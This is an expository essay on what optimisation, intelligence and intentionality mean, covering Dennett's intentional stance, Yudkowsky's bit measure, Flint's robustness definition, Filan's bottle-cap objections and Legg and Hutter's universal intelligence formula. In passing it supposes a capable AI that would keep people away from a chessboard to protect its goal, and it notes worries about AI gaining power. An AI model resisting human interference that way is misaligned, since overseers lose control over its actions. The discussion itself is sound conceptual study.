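# Optimisation Processes and Intelligence: Can High Capability Exist Without High Intentionality?

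## What do optimisation, intelligence and intentionality mean?

An optimisation process is any process that reliably moves some part of the world towards a small set of outcomes, whether or not a mind is involved. Natural selection is the standard example. Over many generations it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which are arrangements of matter so rare that random shuffling would almost never produce them. A chess program does something comparable on a small scale when it finds one of the few good moves among the many legal ones, as does a person who builds a bridge.

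Only the bridge builder clearly acts for reasons. The builder can explain why the bridge has three arches, and would have designed it differently for a wider river. Natural selection has no foresight. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and after long enough the results look designed. People disagree about whether the chess engine acts for reasons. Their disagreement is part of a more general question about whether a system can be very good at bringing about improbable results while having hardly any purposes. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on versions of this question, but they use the key words differently, so some of their apparent disagreement is only about vocabulary.

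### Optimisation and intelligence

Calling something an optimisation process describes what it produces and leaves open how it works inside. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. Only an extremely small fraction of the possible arrangements of the car's atoms would make a vehicle, and shuffling just the air conditioner's parts would almost always leave the car without a working air conditioner. The Corolla is not optimal, because faster and more economical cars are possible, but it is heavily optimised, because its designers had to find one of the very few arrangements that make a working car.

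Intelligence is the ability to achieve results across many kinds of problem with limited resources, so it requires breadth and efficiency as well as optimisation. A pocket calculator lacks breadth. Natural selection is inefficient because it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms to get its results. Yudkowsky, who defines intelligence as efficient optimisation, therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though engineers cannot yet build a butterfly. "Capability" is narrower than "optimisation" or "intelligence" and means only how well a system performs a task, regardless of how it does so.

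Early writers on the dangers of AI often preferred "optimisation process" to "intelligence", because "intelligence" makes people think of a human being, with human motives and an inner life. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what a very powerful and benevolent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky warns the reader that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate term. In *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd point out that a machine with no feelings and nothing human about it could still change the future drastically and in precise ways. Yudkowsky also argued that calling a machine "not really intelligent" doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, since its outputs could wipe out humanity either way.

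"Optimisation" is not a perfectly neutral replacement, since it suggests that something is getting better by somebody's standard. But it lets a discussion of power over outcomes start without a theory of mind.

### Intentionality

Intentionality here means the degree to which a system's own goals and beliefs explain or produce its behaviour. Technical papers more often measure "goal-directedness", which covers goals but not beliefs. Intentionality is also distinct from three related ideas.

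One sense of "intentionality" is aboutness, the way in which a belief or a fear is about something. Philosophers have used the word this way since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) uses a linguistic version of this idea, in which an expression is intentional if swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. For example, a child may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, although they are the same planet. Hopes and idle daydreams are intentional in this sense even when they lead to no action.

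A person can act on a goal without forming a deliberate plan, as when they catch a falling cup. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We would all predict that the mouse will go right, by supposing that it wants the cheese, wants to avoid the cat, and has noticed where each is. We don't need to imagine the mouse deliberating.

The definition of intentionality does not require consciousness. Dennett explicitly sets consciousness aside, pointing out that people successfully treat chess computers as having beliefs and desires without first deciding whether the computers are conscious. A theory of consciousness might still show one day that intentionality and consciousness always occur together.

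### Three ways to predict a chess engine

The 1971 paper is about prediction, and its main example is a chess player trying to guess a computer opponent's next move. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, the player would predict the machine's reply from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature, tracing the input energy through the circuits until the reply was printed. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The stance's one everyday use is predicting breakdowns, for example that the machine won't respond because it is unplugged.

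From the design stance, the player ignores what the computer is made of and relies on what each part is for. Someone who knows the program can work out the computer's move by following the instructions, provided the machine works as designed. The parts can be transistors, multipliers, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences, so the design can be described at several levels. In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

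Finally, the player can take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the machine has, and expecting the machine to make it. This is riskier than the design stance because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a weakness in the program will make the prediction wrong. It also does not usually give a single answer. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett says that it cuts the legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen worth considering, which is a lot of information for very little work.

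The three stances are compatible. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

Over ten years, Dennett came to draw a stronger conclusion about a machine from the intentional stance's success in predicting its behaviour. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires, only that one can predict their behaviour by ascribing some to them. By 1981 he held that any system the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

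That stronger claim has an obvious problem, and Dennett raises it himself with the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and one would correctly predict that it will not move. His reply is that everyone knew this already and made up the beliefs to fit. The stance counts only where it yields predictions that were not available without it. (Researchers have since turned this idea into formal measures.)

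A good engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing beliefs to it, and Martians with unlimited knowledge of physics could predict a stockbroker in the same way. Dennett argues that the Martians would still miss a pattern that exists whether or not an observer needs it to make predictions. They could compute the exact finger movements with which the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but fail to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

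### Competence without comprehension

Dennett also argues that a system can do something well without understanding what it is doing, which he calls "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), he takes the idea from Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one need not know how to make a perfect and beautiful machine in order to make it. Dennett thinks MacKenzie understood the theory exactly and was wrong only to be outraged. He sees the same idea in Alan Turing's work on calculation. The people who once worked as "computers" knew what arithmetic was, but Turing showed that a machine could do their work perfectly without knowing this, by reacting to symbols and to its own current state.

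Dennett's examples from biology clarify the phrase. The larva of the caddis fly catches food in water with a sieve whose features resemble those of a lobster trap. Both sets of features exist for good reasons. People understood the reasons for the trap's features and wrote them down in a patent application, but neither the larva's brain nor the process of natural selection represents the reasons for the sieve's, and nothing else does either. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know that this is the reason for the behaviour.

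*From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett's 2017 book, extends the argument to human culture. He compares a termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. The two look alike, but only the church had a designer who planned it in advance. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, an article on trial and error in invention, objects that this contrast credits human designers with the foresight that Darwin took away from a divine one. The objection has some force, because Dennett also thinks a brain is rather like a termite colony, made of many small parts, none of which understands the whole. He holds that understanding comes late and builds up from parts that lack it. In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, he described mind and understanding as an effect, not a cause.

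Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees. He wrote in 2009 that as a machine's competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all. Still, he puts the burden of proof on those who would attribute comprehension. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018), a reply to a reviewer of the book, he recommends starting from the assumption that an animal lacks human-level comprehension, because comprehension is "almost always optional".

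Comprehension in this sense requires more than intentionality. A mouse can want cheese and know where it is without understanding why eating is good for mice. So a lack of comprehension does not by itself show a lack of goals and beliefs.

### Prediction and cause

The claim that a system has goals and beliefs has two readings. On the descriptive reading, a system is intentional to the degree that we can predict its behaviour well by attributing goals and beliefs to it. On the causal reading, it is intentional to the degree that internal representations of goals and outcomes cause its behaviour.

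A thermostat shows how the descriptive and causal readings of intentionality differ. In a simple one, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the boiler. Someone who says that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder than that will correctly predict that the boiler will come on. On the descriptive reading, the thermostat therefore has some intentionality, though very little; Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. On the causal reading, it has almost none, because nothing in the device represents the warmer room that closing the switch will bring about. A generous reader could still find a belief and a goal of sorts, since the bend in the strip tracks the temperature and the dial fixes a set point.

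A second thermostat could have a small computer that stores a target temperature, predicts how warm the room will be with the boiler on and with it off, and picks whichever comes closer to the target. If it switches at the same moments as the metal strip, the two devices must count as the same on the descriptive reading. They need not on the causal reading, but applying that reading requires looking inside the devices, or changing the stored target and seeing what happens.

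In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test for when to explain behaviour by beliefs and wants. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical account covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food does cover them, so it adds something. For a simple thermostat, one mechanical account already covers every case. The test assesses explanations and does not show what is inside the animal.

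Dennett's *True Believers* separates two empirical claims. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires captures a real pattern in people's behaviour, and the second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces it. He regards the first as established beyond doubt. His main argument for the second is that the brain must have some compact, extendable way of representing things. Adding ten per cent more inputs or possible actions to a designed system tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, yet a finite brain goes on learning new words and theories almost without limit. He considers this a good reason to pursue the hypothesis but well short of proof, and notes that every detailed model of such a system up to then had run into the same explosion in complexity.

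He would not, however, have accepted that the causal question is wholly independent. In his view, an internal state counts as a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance already predicts. He also argued that rich behaviour limits what can be inside a system. The simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As the thermostat gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its inner states become harder to interpret as being about anything except heating its room. This is plausible for people and animals, which have to cope with an open-ended world. It is an empirical question how far it holds for artificial systems, whose designers can produce similar behaviour in very different ways.

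### Six test cases

The thermostat is a useful example because everyone agrees on how it works. Natural selection is also useful, because its products are as impressive as any engineer's even though there is no obvious place in it to look for a goal or a belief.

A conventional chess engine looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. A neural network can instead learn from a very large number of positions to choose a good move without searching through continuations when it plays. An opponent might find the two equally easy to predict by asking what the best move is, although only the engine compares alternatives before it moves.

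A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has learned to continue text and can write a proof or a sales pitch depending on its prompt. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant contrasts a raw language model with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. AlphaGo tries to win from any position, whereas a different prompt can make the raw model do something else entirely. The same participant says that how to define an optimiser or an agent in general is an open research problem.

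The last case is a rat that presses a lever and gets food. Dennett distinguishes "Skinnerian" creatures, which try things out and repeat whatever brought a reward, from "Popperian" ones, which test their options on an inner model before acting. Rats can also learn from a single bad experience to avoid a smell, and Dennett places this ability between the two, as a crude substitute for a model that an experimenter can easily fool. The rat at the lever may be pressing because it wants food and expects to get it, or because earlier rewards have made pressing a habit, and its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the food keeps coming.

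## When does a process count as optimising, and how strongly?

When someone calls natural selection an optimisation process, they mean that its results were unlikely and that the process is responsible for them. Both parts are hard to make precise. One approach is to calculate how improbable the result was, and another is to disturb the process partway through and see whether it still reaches the same result. The two approaches usually agree, but they can disagree even about something as simple as a ball rolling downhill.

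According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the research group Dovetail's wiki, people tend to feel they can recognise an optimising system but struggle to say exactly what makes it one.

### Measuring improbability in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure with two ingredients. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without any optimisation. In the simplest version, all outcomes are equally likely. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

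optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a hall has ten lights, each either on or off, giving 1,024 possible settings. The caretaker wants the seven stage lights on and doesn't care about the other three. She leaves only the stage lights on. Eight settings suit her equally well, because the other three lights have eight possible combinations. She has hit a target of 8 in 1,024, or 1 in 128, which is 7 bits. Each further bit halves the target. Because the scale is logarithmic, even a one-in-a-trillion result is only about 40 bits.

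The score changes a great deal with the ranking and the baseline, although the hall looks the same in every row below.

| What the caretaker wants | How often each light is on by default | Chance of doing at least as well | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven stage lights on | 50% | 8 in 1,024 | 7 bits |
| As many lights on as possible | 50% | 176 in 1,024 | 2.5 bits |
| As few lights on as possible | 50% | 968 in 1,024 | 0.1 bits |
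| The seven stage lights on | 90% | 48% | 1.1 bits |
| The seven stage lights on | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 23.3 bits |

Anyone who can choose the ranking of outcomes afterwards can make any result look optimised. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 flips. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. His answer is that positing a mind is justified only if it shortens the total description of what one observes. Here it doesn't, because describing the supposed preference takes as long as listing the flips. There must also be no better description that leaves optimisation out. If a coin always lands heads, one can describe that pattern without attributing a preference to the coin.

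Biologists need similar discipline when they claim that evolution has optimised an organ. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) asks for a mathematically precise definition of the quantity that the organ supposedly maximises, and for predictions that independent experiments can test. One of its examples is photon counting, at which the visual system could hardly do better.

The baseline is more troublesome. Yudkowsky intends it to represent what an observer would expect if no optimiser were present, so the score measures the observer's surprise. He thinks this partly explains why people say AI has made no progress. They take their own abilities as the baseline, so a solution they find obvious doesn't seem improbable to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it.

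*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposed measures. In the discussion of the post, one critic objected that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised, and so would never find an optimiser. The researcher Alex Altair replied that the surprise is conditional. It is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, whatever the observer actually believes. He also said that bits measure the amount of optimisation but don't define it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

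This reply seems right, but it leaves open what the world would be like without the optimiser. Another critic in the same discussion pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If all conceivable states of the world count equally, the score is the same in both places. Giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert fixes this. But the score then depends mostly on the choice of default probabilities, and choosing them requires working out what makes one task harder than another, which was the original problem.

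The same critic imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits but is no harder, so bits are a poor guide to effort or skill. Early commenters on Yudkowsky's post similarly objected that wealth also lets people achieve unlikely things, and that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needed. Yudkowsky replied to the point about wealth that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. He told another commenter that measuring how impressive a solution is requires something more complicated than optimisation power.

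A high score is not always good evidence of an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence that no optimiser was involved, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

### Taking the size of preferences into account

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. If there are three equally likely outcomes and someone gets the second best, they score 0.58 bits, whether it was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that gives more credit when the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best.

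The natural tool for measuring optimisation is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher average. But only the relative gaps between these numbers mean anything, so adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences unchanged. A measure of optimisation should therefore give the same answer after either change. Altair had already run into this problem when he tried to define optimisation power by how fast utility rises.

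*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers but rejects a measure that solves the problem of arbitrary units and zero points in utility. The measure counts each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upwards, then takes the negative logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The post rejects it because the result depends on what the worst outcome is, even if that outcome could never happen.

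An example suggests that the proposal is even weaker. If the three outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, the worst contributes nothing to expected utility, so all of it comes from the top two, and getting the second best scores 0 bits. It would also score 0 bits if it were worth 1 instead of 9, so the measure fails on the case that motivated it. Under the post's own formula, adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score to about 0.58 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure gave. This contradicts the post's prediction that such additions can push the score arbitrarily low.

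The post also reviews an idea from John Wentworth, who turns the utility function into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. He then measures an action by its cross-entropy with this distribution, which is the average number of bits needed to describe the action's results in a code designed for the distribution. Raising expected utility by one unit lowers this number by exactly one bit. The method takes the size of preferences into account, and comparisons between actions stay the same if one adds a constant to every utility or invents an impossible outcome. But doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits between two actions, so the measure still depends on an arbitrary unit of utility.

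Altair doubts that a measure of optimisation needs utilities. In his view, optimisation is just movement up an ordering, whereas agents need utilities because they must choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent may have to choose between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The order alone doesn't settle which is better. Natural selection makes no such choice, because mutations simply occur and some of the mutants die. If Altair is right, leaving out utilities matters less for optimisation than for agency.

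Some papers use "optimising power" to mean a setting chosen in advance, which is different from Yudkowsky's measure. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a setting of zero leaves the probabilities of four states unchanged, and a higher setting moves probability towards the more valuable states. At a setting of 10, only the best state is still gaining probability. The paper also describes an optimiser that goes straight to a best state at any setting above zero, so the same setting can have very different effects depending on the optimiser. By Yudkowsky's measure, reaching the best of four equally likely states counts as 2 bits of optimisation, however high the setting.

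### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by robustness instead of improbability. Flint's optimising system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations towards a smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. He calls the large set the basin of attraction.

His main example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It stores a current estimate x, starting at 1.0, and an error, (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the right answer. The program uses gradient descent, which means it calculates the slope of the error, moves x slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the slope is nearly zero.

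Now suppose someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running. In most programs, overwriting a central variable would cause a crash or a wrong answer. This program calculates the slope at the new number and moves back towards 1.41421. It may need more steps, but with enough time it produces the same output as if nobody had interfered.

An optimising system can recover from only some disturbances. In Flint's code, changing the estimate to 5 only delays the program. Changing it to −1 makes the program settle on minus the square root of 2, where the error is also zero. Changing it to 100 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the program never settles. Flint's basin includes every number the computer can store, which is too broad, but he does say that every basin has an edge.

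People building a house are robust in a similar way. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. By contrast, moving one billiard ball a few inches while the others are bouncing around will probably leave them all in different places when they stop. A satellite in orbit is less chaotic, but a push puts it in a new orbit, and nothing brings it back. Neither the billiard table nor the satellite is an optimising system, although both end up in some particular state.

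Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can recover from a change of position or speed but not from a barrier in its path. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom makes the whole system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, since a small change to its circuits could disable it.

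A later review of Flint's essay observed that mathematicians already call his target sets attractors. The reviewer also thought half of the definition redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, reach the target.

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define robustness precisely in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. They call a pattern robust for a property, within a set of surroundings, if the grid eventually has that property whichever of those surroundings the pattern starts in. For example, an "eater" is a pattern that destroys small travelling patterns called gliders when they hit it from the right direction. It ends up alone on the board from many starting points, much as the ball ends up at the bottom of the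 valley. A glider is more like the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it does not return to its old path.

Their definition requires a way to judge that the set of surroundings is large and the target small. They considered counting states, counting live cells and measuring how long a description the set needs, but found none of them clearly correct. They also classed the empty board as an optimising system at first, then noticed that this would make every finite pattern qualify, because stray cells that die out by themselves leave any pattern unchanged. Flint's approach therefore still depends on a choice about how to compare sets of outcomes, much as Yudkowsky's depends on a baseline.

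The approaches can disagree about the ball. If the baseline is that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the valley, ending up in the lowest thousandth of it counts as about 10 bits of optimisation. If the baseline is what balls do under gravity, it counts as almost none. On Flint's definition, the ball and valley form an optimising system in both cases. The approaches disagree the other way about a lottery win. Measured by the winner's preferences, it may count as more than 20 bits, but it doesn't meet Flint's definition because a slightly different movement of the numbered balls would have made someone else win.

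### Bottle caps and backup players

A simpler definition than either of these is that a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be with the system missing or its parts in random order. Daniel Filan objects that a bottle cap would then count as optimising for water in the bottle, since the water would spill or evaporate without it. But the cap is only a rigid object that happens to be in the way.

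Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap because it is better described as a solid object of a certain shape, with no mention of optimisation. Flint excludes it because the water merely stays where it is. The target configurations, with all the water inside, are the same as the starting ones, and if a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back in. Flint's criterion may exclude too much. A reader of his essay imagined a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position, and which gives up that goal as soon as someone moves a piece. Its target and starting configurations are also the same, yet it might go to great lengths to keep people away from the board.

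*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, also by Filan, criticises the simple definition from the opposite direction. He borrows a kind of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Most people would still hold Alice responsible, even though she could not have done otherwise.

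In Filan's version, he is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is secretly standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays very badly, dies or disappears. Shin is the better player, so removing Filan would improve his side's chances of winning. According to the simple definition, Filan is not optimising to win, and may even be optimising to lose, although he is thinking about how to win and choosing his moves accordingly.

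So the outcome being worse without a process is neither sufficient nor necessary for that process to count as optimising. It isn't sufficient because the bottle cap makes a difference without optimising, and it isn't necessary because Filan optimises without making the right kind of difference.

One reply to Filan is that if he cared only about his side winning, he made a mistake by not handing the game to Shin. Perhaps his goal was to win by himself, or to have fun. The person who made this reply recognised that it has trouble with false beliefs. Suppose Alice likes paintings and has overwhelming evidence that a button creates beautiful ones, when in fact it destroys paintings. She presses it regularly, so someone who looked only at the results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To get her goal right, we have to consider what she believes, just as we have to consider that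 Filan doesn't know Shin is there. The reply therefore works only if we add beliefs to the simple definition, although we don't need beliefs to describe a ball rolling downhill.

Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the Go game correctly, at least against a weaker opponent. The definition applies to the game as a whole, because the players, the board and the hidden master together tend towards a win from many positions. But they do so whether Filan or Shin chooses the moves. Flint accepts this kind of limitation and rejects the assumption that one can always divide a system into the part that optimises and the part that it acts on.

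### Optimisers without a starting guess

Some readers objected that Flint's picture doesn't fit every optimiser. The square-root program makes a guess and improves it, but a program can also find the best answer by algebra. To minimise (x − 3)², for example, it can calculate the slope, 2(x − 3), set this to zero and solve to get x = 3. It never has a current estimate, so nothing starts far from the answer and moves towards it.

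The reply is that the program runs on a physical computer, which has an initial state. The computer will end up storing the answer 3 from many possible starting contents of its memory. This fits Flint's insistence on studying the complete physical system instead of the abstract calculation.

That gives the algebraic program a starting point, but not the square-root program's unusual ability to recover. If someone overwrites an intermediate result halfway through the algebra, the answer will probably be wrong. Overwriting the place where the answer will go has no effect, because the program writes over it at the end, but the same is true of a trivial program that always stores a zero. If the basin included memory that a program is about to overwrite, almost every program would be an optimiser. It seems better to accept that Flint's definition describes processes that correct themselves, and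 that a program can solve an optimisation problem without being such a process.

### Optimising without a goal

None of these definitions requires the system to represent the outcome it brings about. The ball reaches the bottom of the valley because of gravity and the shape of the ground. Dovetail's researchers accept that such simple systems are optimisers, though boring ones, and find agents more interesting.

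Flint also gives the example of a tree. A seed, a sapling and a tree that has lost several branches all tend to grow towards full size, and a tree can even sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. The arrangement of branches will differ, but the possible full-grown trees are a tiny fraction of the ways the same atoms could be arranged. Flint says that no man-made system can gather and use resources as flexibly in such a wide range of environments.

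He considers the worry that a tree cannot "really" be optimising because it has no intention to grow tall. He answers that people expect a central mind with central intentions because they think they have one themselves. Most optimising systems have no such mind, and he thinks that human minds are also less centralised than they seem. One can accept the claim about trees without accepting the claim about people, because his definition refers to what happens after a disturbance and leaves open what causes the recovery.

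So neither a high score in bits nor great robustness shows intentionality on the causal reading. On the descriptive reading, the ball also has almost no intentionality because, as with Dennett's lectern, anyone could already predict what it will do. The robot that pushes the ball over barriers does have a stored goal that affects what it does. But we learn this from how the robot works, because the ball reaching the bottom is not enough to establish it.

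The reviewer who compared Flint's definition to attractors thought it leaves out learning, an essential feature of agents. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bacteria spreading through a population and a planet in runaway warming are both optimising in Flint's sense, but the reviewer thought an AI that can learn its way around an unfamiliar world calls for very different precautions.

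## How can a general optimiser be told from a specialised part?

A system can hit a very small target, and recover from many disturbances on the way, yet be useless for a second task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. Yudkowsky points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength. His full definition of intelligence is therefore "efficient cross-domain optimization".

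### Breadth and efficiency

A narrow system is easy to defeat from outside its domain. A tiger will chase someone who runs and wait under the tree if they climb it, but it can't cope with poisoned meat. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves per second, but it could not have defended itself if Kasparov had physically attacked the machine.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method, however broad, can optimise well in every possible universe, and most possible universes have no regularities to exploit. People do well only in fairly orderly universes, and even there they are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs.

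Natural selection is broad enough to have produced both the bee and the beaver, and it can act on any gene that affects reproduction, whether through chemistry, flight or courtship. Yet Yudkowsky describes it as design with an intelligence of zero. It tests variants by letting millions of organisms live and die, whereas an engineer can rule out a whole class of designs at once by noticing what they have in common. Yudkowsky quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student working for an hour can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. Zero is an exaggeration, however, because he defines intelligence as optimisation divided by the resources used, which for natural selection gives a very small number above zero.

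### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

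Yudkowsky's definition offers an answer, because it divides a system's optimisation power by the resources the system used. A dictator's army and police are resources, so they lower his score. Taken literally, though, the division gives odd results. A switch that achieves 1 bit of optimisation with one joule would score 10,000 times as high as an engineer who achieves 100 bits with a million joules. There is also no obvious way to convert joules, soldiers and the loyalty of a political party into a common unit.

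Comparing people who have the same resources works better. Yudkowsky similarly suggests asking how much thought it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. For Stalin, we would ask how well other people would have done with his authority, so he would get no credit for merely having it. But he also had to acquire that authority, which took some mixture of skill and luck, and a single career doesn't show how much of each.

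Patel's objection works against the short definition but not against a version that holds resources fixed. That version doesn't address his empirical claim that getting better at tasks like coding is not strongly correlated with gaining power. One reader replied that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and that thousands of copies could work together. That would be a reason to expect a capable AI to gain power, but not to define intelligence as power.

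### A formula for general intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
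- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

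Deep Blue scores badly on Legg and Hutter's formula because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. They compare it with a program that records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The program takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly but learn easy patterns in almost every environment, so it scores higher. The formula therefore separates general systems from specialised ones, although a system can outscore Deep Blue without doing anything that people would find impressive. Legg and Hutter are not sure that humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

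The formula also handles the case of Stalin without dividing by anything. His army and his office would belong to the environment, and every agent faces the same list of environments. The sum covers so many environments that one lucky result counts for little. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. He gives the player the note if they say yes and keeps it if they say no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say yes. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one, so a player who missed the pattern may survive, even though saying yes was the intelligent choice.

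The formula does not account for how much computation an agent uses between actions. Legg and Hutter consider it superfluous or wrong to put resource limits into a definition of intelligence. They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Others disagree, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The drawback of leaving resources out is that a system that checked every possible plan before each action would score the same as one that quickly worked out the best plan.

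*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as a justification for the weights. This matters because simple environments dominate the sum, and the environments people care about may not be simple. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

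Even an exact score would not reveal how a system works. Legg and Hutter consider a gigantic look-up table that contains a good response to every situation, all worked out in advance. They would count it as highly intelligent if it performed well in a wide range of environments, and they say they don't care how it does so. The goal in their formula is the reward that the environment provides, so a high score shows that the agent's actions lead to reward, but not that anything inside the agent represents it. The formula therefore measures generality and capability, but does not settle whether a system has intentionality on the causal reading.

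### Parts that a system cannot do without

A part can be essential to achieving a goal without pursuing it. Filan's example in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* is his own liver. Without it he could not earn money, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything that would make him much richer. Under a definition based only on what difference a thing makes, the liver would therefore count as optimising his bank balance. Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap because it is just a solid object of a certain shape, but the liver is too complicated to exclude that way. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down waste, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

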